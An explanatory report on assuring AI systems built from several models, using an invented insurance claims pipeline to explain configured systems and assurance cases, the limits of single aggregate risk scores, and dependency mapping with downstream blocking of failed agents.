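# Assuring AI systems built from several models without a single risk score

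## What a multi-model deployment is and what it means to assure one

A multi-model deployment is a working system in which two or more AI models, usually together with tools and data sources, contribute to one result. For example, an insurer may use one model to read a customer's documents and another to judge whether the policy covers the damage. Assuring a system means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a stated claim about it is true. Engineers have long assured aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, but AI models give them less basis for such confidence. Combining several models adds another difficulty, because the system can fail even when every part passes its tests.

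Multi-model systems are already in use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 59% of the deployed systems in their survey used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question and the paper warns against reading its figures as fixed prevalence. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from the insurer Allianz, describes seven specialised AI agents that handle steps from coverage checks to fraud detection before a person makes the final payout decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that small food-spoilage claims in Australia take less than a day to process, down from around seven days.

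Teams combine models mostly for mundane reasons. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send simple subtasks to a cheaper model, and others need a speech model as well as a language model. One team keeps an old model running alongside its successor because the newer model would break the workflow built around the old one.

### How the parts fit together

A large language model takes text, and sometimes images, as input and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a policy or move money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two layers of software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcome back as new input; it can also stop and wait for approval. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. An agent is a model that uses these layers to plan,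 act and observe in a repeated cycle.

Retrieval searches for documents and places them in the model's input, so that an answer can rest on the current policy wording. Memory carries information from earlier steps to later ones. An orchestrator splits a job into subtasks, hands them out and puts the results together. It may be an agent itself or conventional workflow software. If it is an agent, its mistakes matter more than most, because the agents that receive the subtasks generally do not see the full task (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). The Australian insurer Suncorp has a reference design that uses workflow software, with a fixed map of the claims process in which agents carry out individual tasks, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. Human approval is a point at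 which the system waits for a person.

A component is any part of the deployment whose failure can affect the result, including a prompt, a permission check or a human approver.

Most deployments are more constrained than the word "agent" suggests. Sixteen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth followed a structured workflow, and 68% of the systems in their survey ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives for their 2026 report and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in the middle of that year. Where a system had several agents, one usually passed the case to the next and did no further work on it.

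### An invented claims pipeline

In this invented example, an insurer settles household claims with a pipeline of this kind. Model A reads the customer's documents and extracts what broke, when it broke and what the repair cost. A retrieval tool fetches the policy. Model B compares these facts with the policy and proposes to pay or to refuse. A second instance of Model A reads the documents again and reviews the proposal. A payment tool then sends the money, but any sum above 5,000 dollars first needs a person's approval.

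A customer's insurance policy begins on 10 June, but her kitchen pipe burst on 4 June. She claims 4,200 dollars and gives 12 June as the date of the damage on the form. A photo of the plumber's handwritten report shows the true date.

| Component | The test it passed | What it does with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, extracting | Returns the right date and amount in 98% of typed files | Takes 12 June from the form and misses the handwritten date |
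| Retrieval tool | Fetches the right policy for every test customer | Fetches the right policy, in force from 10 June |
| Model B | Agrees with experienced assessors in 97% of cases, given correct facts | Proposes to pay, which is right on the facts it received |
| Model A, reviewing | Catches nine in ten wrong decisions planted in typed files | Takes 12 June from the form again and confirms the payment |
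| Payment tool | Pays the exact amount, once, and only after a review | Pays 4,200 dollars |
| Human approver | Catches most false claims among the payments she sees | Never sees this one, because it is below the limit |

Every test result in the middle column is accurate. But the insurer tested Model A on typed files, and customers also send photographs of handwriting. It tested Model B with correct facts, so it did not learn what happens when the facts are wrong. It counted the review as a second opinion, although the reviewer is the same model with the same weakness. Reid and colleagues call part of this problem the "task verification gap", in which each agent's output is checked but nobody checks the final result against the system's task. A trial of the whole pipeline would have exposed the problem only if it had included a handwritten page that contradicted the form.

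Safety engineers would distinguish a failure, a hazard and a harm in this episode. A failure is a component or system not doing what it should, and here Model A returned the wrong date. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. Here, a payment order based on that date was ready to go out, with no effective check remaining before payment. Harm is the damage itself, which was the loss of 4,200 dollars.

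Failure and harm do not always go together. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) makes this point central to its method for evaluating AI systems, which nobody has yet validated in practice. If the customer had claimed 6,000 dollars, the approver might have read the plumber's note, and the failure would have cost the insurer nothing. Harm can also occur without failure. A fraudster who forges a consistent set of documents and stays below the approval limit may get paid even though every component works as the insurer intended.

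### Safe agents and safe collections of agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia start their 2025 report from the premise that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Interaction changes how much damage a familiar error does, because an agent typically builds on flawed input from another agent as if it were valid. It also makes new failures possible, such as false agreement among several agents. The report names six failure modes, including cascading errors and conflicts between agents' separate goals. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues conclude that the organisation should assemble the agents as it means to deploy them and test them together over many rounds of interaction in a controlled environment.

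Two preprints support the premise with formal arguments. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which the designers forbid an outcome that requires two capabilities. One agent has the first capability and another has the second, so neither can reach the outcome alone, but together they can. In the insurer's case, one component might have permission to change a customer's bank details and another to release payments. Neither could send money to a stranger by itself, but together they could. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly concludes that two agents that send each other numbers can each be safe on every input when they run alone but form an unsafe system when they run together.

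These proofs show that guarantees for the parts do not imply a guarantee for the whole, but they don't measure how often real combinations go wrong. Combining models can also help. Reid and colleagues note that several agents voting on a decision may correct one another's errors, and in their 2026 report they find little room for miscommunication in systems that pass the whole context from one specialist to the next. The premise is therefore best read as a warning against inferring that a system is safe because its parts are, not as a prediction that a system with more models will be less safe than a system with one.

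### The configured system

If results for the parts do not settle the question, the thing to assure is the whole system as it runs. Srivastava calls this the configured system, which includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and operating context. When there are several models, the configured system includes all of them. An insurer that raises its approval limit from 5,000 to 10,000 dollars changes its configured system even if every model stays the same, and its old evidence about the size of possible losses no longer applies. Updating a model also changes the configured system, which is why Reid and colleagues want any agent that has received a model update to be tested again.

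In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and urge regulators and developers to concentrate on the second. They argue that system failures arise from complexity and the tight coupling of parts as well as from component faults. They also make the much stronger claim that aligning opaque models is an intractable problem. The argument for assuring the configured system does not depend on that claim, because even an excellent model does not determine who may authorise a payment or which documents reach the reviewer.

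The boundary of the configured system is partly a matter of choice. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the boundary of assurance as relative, because an assured combination can become a component of a larger one. Model A may reach the insurer as a vendor's package with its own prompts and filters, and a broker may plug the insurer's entire pipeline into a comparison service. Anyone who vouches for such a system has to state whether they are vouching for the package, the pipeline or the comparison service.

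### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The classical way to present assurance is an assurance case, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes as an organised body of claims, evidence and argument. A claim here is a statement about the system or its surroundings, not a customer's insurance claim, such as "The pipeline does not pay for damage that occurred before the policy began." Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that bear on the claim, such as the number of wrong payments when the insurer runs 500 files with conflicting dates through the complete pipeline. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through smaller claims. The invented insurer had plenty of evidence but no argument that led from accuracy on typed files to accuracy on the files customers actually send.

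Testing a whole system for long enough to show that it is safe is impractical when failures must be extremely rare. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50–50. The target for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is no more than about one in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. Knowledge of how the system works improves the odds considerably. Someone who is already 95% confident, on other grounds, that it contains no relevant faults can take *n* hours without failure as a sign that another 10*n* are likely. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that this stronger inference may not apply to machine-learned components, because training leaves their inner workings opaque.

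An insurer can tolerate far more errors than an airline, so testing will provide more of the assurance it needs. But by the same reasoning, if a trial of 1,000 customer claims produces no false payments, there is at most a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also produce none. Even that figure rests on the generous assumption that the next 1,000 customers resemble the last.

That supposition is an assumption, meaning that it must be true for the safety argument to hold but the system does not guarantee it. Another assumption is that plumbers date their reports honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers' assumptions about a system's environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort. Assumptions are easy to confuse with dependencies. One component depends on another if a change or failure in the second can change the behaviour of the first. Model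 B depends on Model A for its facts, and both instances of Model A depend on a vendor who may update the model overnight. The expectation that the vendor will give notice first is an assumption.

### Three tasks and the decision they serve

Assuring a multi-model deployment means mapping its dependencies, making its assumptions explicit, and watching leading indicators. A leading indicator is a measurement that can show danger growing before harm occurs, whereas a lagging indicator counts harm already done. False payments that the insurer's auditors find at the end of the year are a lagging indicator. As leading indicators, the insurer could use some of the measures that Reid and colleagues propose for human reviewers, such as the time a reviewer spends on each case or the share of planted errors the reviewer catches. If the approver's average falls from six minutes a file to 40 seconds,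 the insurer has reason to act before any money is missing. Losses can take a long time to appear. In the study by Pan and colleagues, a healthcare team whose agents prepare requests for insurance approval learns of errors only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

Each task would have given the invented insurer a chance to catch its mistake. A map of dependencies would have shown that extraction and review depend on the same model. A written list of assumptions would have had to include "customers send typed documents", which any claims handler could have corrected. Counting the files with handwritten pages from the first week would have shown how often the pipeline ran outside the conditions it was tested under.

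At the end, the insurer decides whether to run this configured system, and on what terms. It might deploy the pipeline as it stands, send every file with a handwritten page to a person, lower the approval limit to 1,000 dollars, or hold the system back until a different model does the reviewing. To choose among these options, it needs to know which weakness the pipeline has, and a single risk score for the whole pipeline would not identify it.

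## What a single risk score leaves out, and the case for having one

An aggregate risk score is one number or grade that combines different risks, components or kinds of harm. It is appealing because an organisation can compare it with a limit, and a board member can read it without knowing how the system works. The objections to such scores are easier to judge by looking at a published formula.

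### Inside one published score

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score for the individual actions of an AI agent, such as submitting a form or moving money. Their method, which they present in a preprint, judges an action along several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and in several contexts, such as an untrusted website. For each dimension, and each context in which it applies, a language model assigns a score *s* between 0 and 1, which a person can correct. Each dimension has a weight *u*, and each context has a weight *p* within its dimension. The total, gamma, is:

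gamma = sum over all dimensions of *u* × (sum over that dimension's contexts of *p* × *s*)

The context weights within a dimension add up to 1, so gamma cannot exceed the sum of the dimension weights. Dividing gamma by that sum and multiplying by 100 gives a normalised gamma between 0 and 100, which is a weighted average of all the scores. Under the sample policy, the agent goes ahead by itself below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the decision to a human above 60.

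Satta Chiris and Mishra also report how unevenly the risk is spread. They compute a variance, the weighted average of each score's squared distance from the overall average. An optional concentration coefficient is 200 times the square root of the variance, so it too runs from 0 to 100. Both measures are zero when all the scores are equal and rise when a few scores stand out.

These extra measures can reveal a risk that someone who sees only the gamma score would have no reason to look for. The preprint suggests giving 50% of the weight to core dimensions, 40% to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to risks peculiar to the action. Suppose an action scores 0.2 on everything except its one peculiar risk, where it scores the maximum of 1. Its normalised gamma is 28, and the sample policy approves it automatically. But its concentration coefficient is 48, and the preprint's guide to interpretation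 recommends a targeted review when a low gamma comes with a high variance.

In the preprint's worked example, a web agent is about to open an account on an untrusted site using someone's personal data. Gamma comes to 0.58 (58 on the scale of 100), just under the limit for referral to a human, although consent scores 0.80 and autonomy 0.72. The agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity. The output also labels a variance of 0.07 "uncertainty", which is misleading because the variance measures how much the scores differ from one another, not how sure anyone is of them. A language model that wrongly scored every dimension at 0.2 would produce a variance of zero.

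AURA can chart the scores by dimension, and its rules can override the total, for example by escalating any action with a medium legal risk. The problems below arise when the person deciding sees only the total.

### Equal averages, different tails

Suppose an insurer finds two faults in its claims pipeline. One has a 1% chance of costing 1,000 dollars in a given month, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of costing 10 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 10 dollars for each fault. A score based on expected loss would rate the faults the same, although the insurer would barely notice losing 1,000 dollars and might not survive losing 10 million.

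Risk analysts have measures for the tail of a distribution, meaning its rare and severe outcomes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends two that are common in finance. Value-at-risk at 99.9% is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 99.9% of the time. Expected shortfall at 99.9% is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. Applied to the two faults, they give these results:

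| Measure (in dollars) | 1% chance of losing 1,000 | One-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Value-at-risk at 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Value-at-risk ranks the smaller loss as worse because it ignores losses beyond its cutoff, where a one-in-a-million event lies. Expected shortfall gives the two faults different scores at 99.9% but not at 99%. Replacing the average with a tail measure therefore helps only if the analyst chooses a measure and confidence level that capture the loss in question.

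Test results can have the same problem. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard from September 2026 that rates 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. It rates single models rather than deployments, and a higher score means safer behaviour. The team rewords each item in several ways and places it in a simulated workplace scenario. Users can choose between an average over all versions and a worst-case score, which counts only a model's lowest result on each item.

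Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost identical average safety scores of 72.42, 72.35 and 72.31. Their worst-case scores are 35.83, 50.28 and 49.28. Some drop is expected because a worst case can never be better than an average, and all 18 models drop by between 15 and 37 points. But Llama's worst-case score is 14 points below Gemma's because its safety depends much more on how someone phrases the request, a difference the averages don't show.

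### Multiplying ratings that have no unit

Many organisations rate the likelihood and the severity of a hazard from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, and so does one with likelihood 5 and severity 2. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank hazards without showing how much more likely a 5 is than a 2, and multiplying them requires that information.

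Multiplying a likelihood rating by a severity rating can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If each step on both five-point scales stands for a factor of ten, likelihood might run from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and severity from 100 dollars to 1 million. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then scores 5 and has an expected loss of 10 dollars, while a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 but has an expected loss of only 1 dollar. Equal scores can also represent different expected losses. Likelihood 2 with severity 5 and likelihood 5 with severity 2 both score 10, and on these scales both have an expected loss of 100 dollars. But if the top severity rating stood for 10 million dollars, the first would have an expected loss of 1,000 dollars and the second still 100.

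The usual way to display such ratings is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which uses one grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. A grid keeps likelihood and severity visible, and it need not multiply them. Some engineering methods add a third rating, for how easily people would detect a failure, and combine all three into a single "risk priority number".

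Cox's 2008 critique of risk matrices is a standard reference for the objection. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues cite it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) when they warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when used to compare domains or allocate resources. They also note, however, that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk scores and matrices as well as probability distributions, and that its examples of scores include "moderate" and "critical".

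### Weights that decide the ranking

Someone has to choose the weights in an aggregate score, and that choice can determine the result. If the five dimensions in AURA's worked case start with equal weights, giving consent one and a half times the weight of each of the others would raise the total from 58 to 60. The decision would then go to a human, even though nothing about the agent or the website had changed.

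The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues puts one such choice in the user's hands. A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts against it, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves. With *s* as the safety score, *c* as a capability score and *w* as the weight between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

At *w* = 0 the result depends only on how the model behaved in the tests, and at *w* = 1 only on capability. Emmerson and colleagues report that changing *w* can substantially change the models' ratings and order. In an invented example, a strong model has a safety score of 85 and a capability of 50, and a weak one has 70 and 20. At *w* = 0 the strong model leads by 85 to 70, but at *w* = 0.5 the weak one leads by about 75 to 65. The order reverses at a *w* of roughly 0.29, and no experiment can establish whether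 0.2 or 0.4 is the right setting.

The weight given to each kind of risk also matters. The dashboard covers four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the published snapshot, the overall scores match a plain average of the four, so helping someone build a weapon counts as much as manipulating public opinion. xAI scores 59.6 overall and the Chinese developer Z.ai scores 59.3, but xAI is ten points ahead on cyber offence and almost seven behind on manipulation. Doubling the weight of manipulation would put Z.ai ahead, 57.0 to 55.9. A company that wants a model for a public chat service and one that wants a coding assistant might reasonably weight the categories differently, and so disagree about which developer's models are safer.

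Letting users see and change these settings in the dashboard helps, but they may not grasp what follows from them. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small and consisted of whoever was easy to recruit. The questionnaire also measured what people believed they understood, which, if anything, probably overstates their real understanding.

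### Harms without an exchange rate

Better measurement can reduce some of these difficulties, but it does not help when the harms are of different kinds. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two versions of its pipeline. With version A, it would pay out 40,000 dollars a year on false claims and send private documents to the wrong customer 12 times. With version B, it would pay out 90,000 dollars and misdirect documents twice. Adding these harms together requires a price for each misdirected document. Version A has the lower total if that price is below 5,000 dollars, and version B has the lower total if it is above. At 1,000 dollars, for example, the totals are 52,000 dollars for A and 92,000 for B, while at 10,000 dollars they are 160,000 for A and 110,000 for B.

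The insurer could look up its past settlements, but they show only what a leak costs the insurer, and the customer whose medical letter went to a neighbour may value it quite differently. A danger to life would require another rate. If the pipeline delayed an urgent repair to a leaking gas boiler, somebody could die, and to calculate a total the insurer would have to decide how many avoided false payments make up for that chance.

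Ziosi and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the most capable general-purpose systems. Economic damage, physical injury, erosion of trust and violations of rights may seem incommensurable, meaning that they can't all be measured on a common scale. Established risk management does allow trade-offs. Under the "globally at least equivalent" principle, an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This requires some way to judge what counts as equal, and the people who benefit from the reduction may not be the people who bear the remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a system unacceptable overall. Under a weighted sum, by default it does not, because a good result elsewhere can always offset a bad one. Setting a separate gate for each harm prevents this offsetting.

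### What numbers can do

There is still a good case for measuring risk with numbers, partly because the usual alternative to a bad number is a word like "medium", which a team can use without stating its reasons. To put a hazard's probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the team has to decide what it is counting and over what period, and a critic can then ask for the evidence.

Probabilistic risk assessment traces sequences of events that could end in harm, and estimates how likely each one is and how severe its consequences would be. It rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme. Engineers at nuclear plants use it to calculate the probability of sequences that could damage the reactor core, and to decide where to put safeguards. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the method to general-purpose AI systems. They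 criticise current AI assessments for often relying on undocumented assumptions, and ask assessors to record the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate.

Because AI has so little history of failures, Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. These bands avoid the problem of multiplying ratings because they have units. For example, a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, combined with a loss between $100,000 and $1 million, gives an expected loss between $10 and $1,000, and the width of that range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

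Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the traditional method does not transfer easily. An analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates mathematically. A neural network cannot be split into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with an update or a new setting. A multi-model deployment lies somewhere in between, because it has identifiable components, such as a retrieval tool or a payment limit, but the models among them are opaque. The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues still produces a report card with aggregated estimates, which they intend as one input to a decision, alongside other evidence and criteria for what is acceptable.

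Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, argue that numerical estimates also let decision-makers rank scenarios and weigh risks against benefits. Estimates can show at which step AI adds most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would help most. They can also include a stated level of confidence, which is useful when little is known. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numbers are more accurate than descriptions, and they warn against "quantitative bias", the tendency to give a figure too much weight because it looks precise. They point out that a model of phishing will underestimate the risk if it assumes, for convenience, that every attack is independent and equally likely to succeed, because attackers learn from their failures.

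Perrier illustrates such a comparison with an invented delivery business that has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage has a probability distribution for its results. Where AI takes over a stage, Perrier usually assumes a better typical result but adds a small chance of an extreme one. The robotic picker, for instance, cuts the average time from 10 units to 8 but has a 2% chance of a very long delay. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs thousands of times, each time drawing a random result for each stage and adding the results up.

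The stages influence one another, and Perrier models this in two ways. A copula links the separate distributions with chosen correlations. A Markov chain moves the process between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a set probability for each move.

| Model of dependence | Use of AI | Mean | Value-at-risk at 95% | Expected shortfall at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
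| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | One stage | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | One stage | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

With the copula, full automation improves the mean and the value-at-risk but worsens the expected shortfall. With the Markov chain, it worsens all three. A manager who received only the value-at-risk would automate everything under the copula and nothing under the Markov chain. Perrier chose the rare disasters by hand, so the figures are not evidence about real AI, but they do show that an assumption about dependence can reverse such a decision.

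The copula version also appears to add unlike quantities. Without AI, the average forecasting error is 0%, the average picking time is 10 units and the average delivery time is about 3, and the simulated mean of 12.97 is close to their sum. In such a sum, a negative forecasting error would offset slow picking. The method does not require adding unlike quantities, and because Perrier states every distribution, a reader can find the flaw in a few minutes, which supports the advocates' point about exposing assumptions.

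*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses a tail measure, value-at-risk, to choose among chains of agents. Its algorithm searches a map of the possible chains for the one with the lowest value-at-risk. The loss of a chain is the worst loss of any agent in it, which suits safety violations better than costs, because costs add up. The algorithm splits a risk budget among the agents instead of testing every chain, which would take too long because the number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose the budget is 5% and the loss is the share of invented statements in an agent's output. If one agent stays below 4% invented statements in 98% of runs, and the next stays below 6% in 97% of runs, then neither exceeds 6% in at least 95% of runs. This holds even if the two tend to exceed their limits together, because the chance that at least one does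 so is at most 2% + 3%.

If the agents' losses are independent, the estimate is also close to the best possible. With a budget of 10%, the target is the 90th percentile of losses on the best chain, and given enough samples, the estimate lies no higher than the 90.5th. In simulated tasks such as steering through rooms and carrying boxes, the algorithm found the same chain as an exhaustive search every time, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points. When Shabadi and Alur made the losses correlated, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down when the losses were perfectly correlated. These tests used reinforcement learning agents, not language models. For language models, Shabadi and Alur expect that a usable measure of loss may require another model or a human as judge, either of which can be costly and unreliable.

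Estimates also support thresholds. Touzet and colleagues outline a scheme in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Aviation already has such limits, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the regulator sets them, not the airlines or manufacturers. But the five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, including nuclear power and finance, all supplement probabilities with deterministic requirements, which demand a guarantee against certain unacceptable events whatever the estimated odds. AI developers can rarely offer such guarantees because their models are so opaque.

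### One failure path and the whole system

Most of the sound uses of numbers in this literature concern a defined scenario. Touzet and colleagues insist that a probability estimate means little without an account of how one event leads to the next. They treat a model's score on a capability test as an input to such an account, not a substitute for it.

Suppose the invented insurer from the first section receives 10,000 claims a year, and 200 of them include a handwritten page that contradicts the date on the form. Model A misses the contradiction in 40% of these, which leaves 80. The reviewing instance of the same model misses 90% of those, which leaves 72. Three quarters of the 72 are below the approval limit, so 54 false claims go through. At an average of 2,000 dollars each, this path costs the insurer 108,000 dollars a year.

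The insurer can check each of these figures against its own files and use them to estimate the effect of a change. A different reviewing model that missed only 30% of the 80 errors would cut the loss to 36,000 dollars, and the insurer can compare the saving of 72,000 dollars with the price of that model. If the insurer knows only that there are between 100 and 400 contradictory pages, the loss lies between 54,000 and 216,000 dollars, and counting the pages is an obvious next step. The calculation can still go wrong, but a critic would know where to look for the error. For example, if the insurer had assumed that the reviewer misses only 10% of errors, the rate on typed files, it would have ignored the weakness that the two instances share and put the loss at 12,000 dollars.

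A number for the whole pipeline is much harder to defend. It would have to include every path to harm, such as forged documents, leaked files, delayed repairs and faulty vendor updates, and any path that nobody has thought of would count as zero. The paths can also affect one another. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that even a single risk from the most advanced AI may consist of a set of interacting scenarios rather than one dominant scenario, and that it is unclear how to express such a set in one measure or even several.

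A total can still be useful when it covers one kind of harm in one unit. The insurer's finance department may want to know how much money to set aside for false payments next year. It could reasonably estimate this by adding up the expected losses from known paths and allowing a margin for unknown ones. That sum would not help the insurer decide how many misdirected files are too many.

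## Mapping dependencies inside and outside the organisation

A dependency map records which components of a system rely on which others. For the invented claims pipeline, it would show that review and extraction rely on the same model.

In mathematical terms the map is a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges).

### Drawing the map

Mapping begins with a list of components and their versions. Each model's entry should also include its provider and prompt, and each tool's entry should include its permissions. A model that does two jobs needs an entry for each job. The extractor and the reviewer both run on Model A, but they have different prompts and inputs, so a new prompt for one leaves the other unchanged.

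The insurer then draws an arrow from each component to any other that uses its output or calls it as a tool. The arrows point in the direction a fault would travel. For example, Model B calls the retrieval tool, so the arrow runs from the retrieval tool to Model B.

Some components affect one another without exchanging anything because they share a resource. The map therefore needs a node for each base model and its provider. It also needs one for every set of login credentials and one for the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can find passages with similar meanings. An evaluation judge, a model that marks other models' answers in tests, is easy to forget because it never handles a claim. If the insurer had Model A mark the reviewer's test answers, a blind spot in Model A could spoil both the review and the evidence that the review works. Reid and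 colleagues warn that a judge may make the same errors as the system it judges.

Finally, every arrow needs an owner who hears about changes at the supplying end and decides whether the receiving end needs new tests. Without one, two careful teams can still cause a failure. Suppose the extraction team changes the extractor to return the date of the repair bill when a form gives no date of damage. Fewer fields come back empty, but Model B now treats the date of the bill as the date of the damage, and nobody has told the team that runs Model B.

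This map of the claims pipeline groups its 15 arrows by supplier. We assume that one service account, a login for software, both reads policies and sends payments. For now, the map leaves out the providers and the workflow software that moves files between steps.

| Component | Components that use it directly | How many components a fault in it can reach | Owner of these arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
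| Customer's file | Extractor, retrieval tool, reviewer, approver | 6 | Claims intake |
| Model A | Extractor, reviewer | 5 | AI platform team |
| Embedding model | Retrieval tool | 5 | AI platform team |
| Service account | Retrieval tool, payment tool | 5 | IT security |
| Extractor | Model B | 4 | Claims assessment |
| Retrieval tool | Model B | 4 | Policy administration |
| Model B | Reviewer | 3 | Claims assessment |
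| Reviewer | Payment tool; approver, above 5,000 dollars | 2 | Payments |
| Approver | Payment tool, above 5,000 dollars | 1 | Payments |

### Ancestors and descendants

A component's descendants are all the components you can reach from it by following the arrows forwards, and its ancestors are all those you can reach by following the arrows backwards. Descendants show how far a fault could travel, and their number is in the third column of the table. Ancestors show where to look for the cause of a fault. All nine other components are ancestors of the payment tool, so a wrong payment could have started in any of them.

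Counting descendants helps find components that many others depend on, but it does not single out Model A, because a fault in the embedding model can also reach five components. Model A stands out because it reaches the reviewer by two routes. One runs through the extractor and Model B and is unavoidable, because a reviewer has to receive the work it reviews. The other runs directly from Model A to the reviewer, and this direct route is why the review failed.

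This suggests testing any check in a system by looking for a component that supplies both the check and the work under review, and that reaches the check by a route bypassing that work. The claims pipeline has two such components, Model A and the customer's file. Model A's trouble with handwriting affects both extraction and review, and a forged document in the file can mislead both. If the insurer moves the review to a model from another developer, the direct arrow from Model A to the reviewer disappears, and Model A then affects the reviewer only through the work it reviews. The forged document is still a problem, and solving it would take information from outside the file, such as a phone call to the plumber.

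The human approver provides an independent check because she reads the file herself rather than relying on Model A, but she only reviews claims above 5,000 dollars. For the customer who claimed 4,200 dollars, every component that read the date ran on Model A. The arrows on the map should show conditions like this threshold, because omitting them makes the system look better protected than it is.

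An arrow means only that a fault can pass from one component to another. The map shows that the extractor and the reviewer share a model, but the insurer has to measure how often both fail on the same file. The map also doesn't show who can stop whom, which hazard analysts draw in separate control diagrams.

### Blocking everything downstream of a failure

An organisation can also use the graph to decide automatically which agents may run. The preprint *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of the statistical models they use. People update these inventories periodically, which the preprint argues is too slow for agents whose prompts, tools and base models can change between reviews. In the proposed scheme, software scans the agents' configuration files after every change and registers each agent's model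 version, tools and declared suppliers, along with a code that changes whenever the prompt does. The agent must then pass a set of tests, and it cannot run unless the inventory lists it as validated.

An agent that passes its own tests is still blocked if any of its ancestors in the dependency graph has failed or is itself blocked. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this rule blocks exactly the descendants of the failed agents. Their proof traces a blocked agent back to the ancestor responsible. If that ancestor is itself blocked, another must be responsible further back. Because the graph is finite and has no loops, the search has to end at an agent that failed its own tests.

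They then simulated an inventory of 17 agents joined by 15 arrows. They made the agent that orchestrates trades fail and let the other 16 pass. The rule blocked six of those 16 and left ten running. One of the blocked agents only formats reports. It draws on an agent that sends alerts about breached limits, which draws on a monitor of trading positions, which draws on the failed orchestrator. The formatter also draws on a document classifier that is still running, but one failed agent anywhere upstream is enough to block it.

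According to the list of dependencies, a failure of either the credit decision engine or the portfolio risk agent would have blocked four other agents, and a failure of the capital reporting agent would have blocked three. Of the four agents in the most critical risk class, the trade orchestrator would therefore block the most others if it failed. An institution could use such a list to decide where extra testing would prevent the most disruption.

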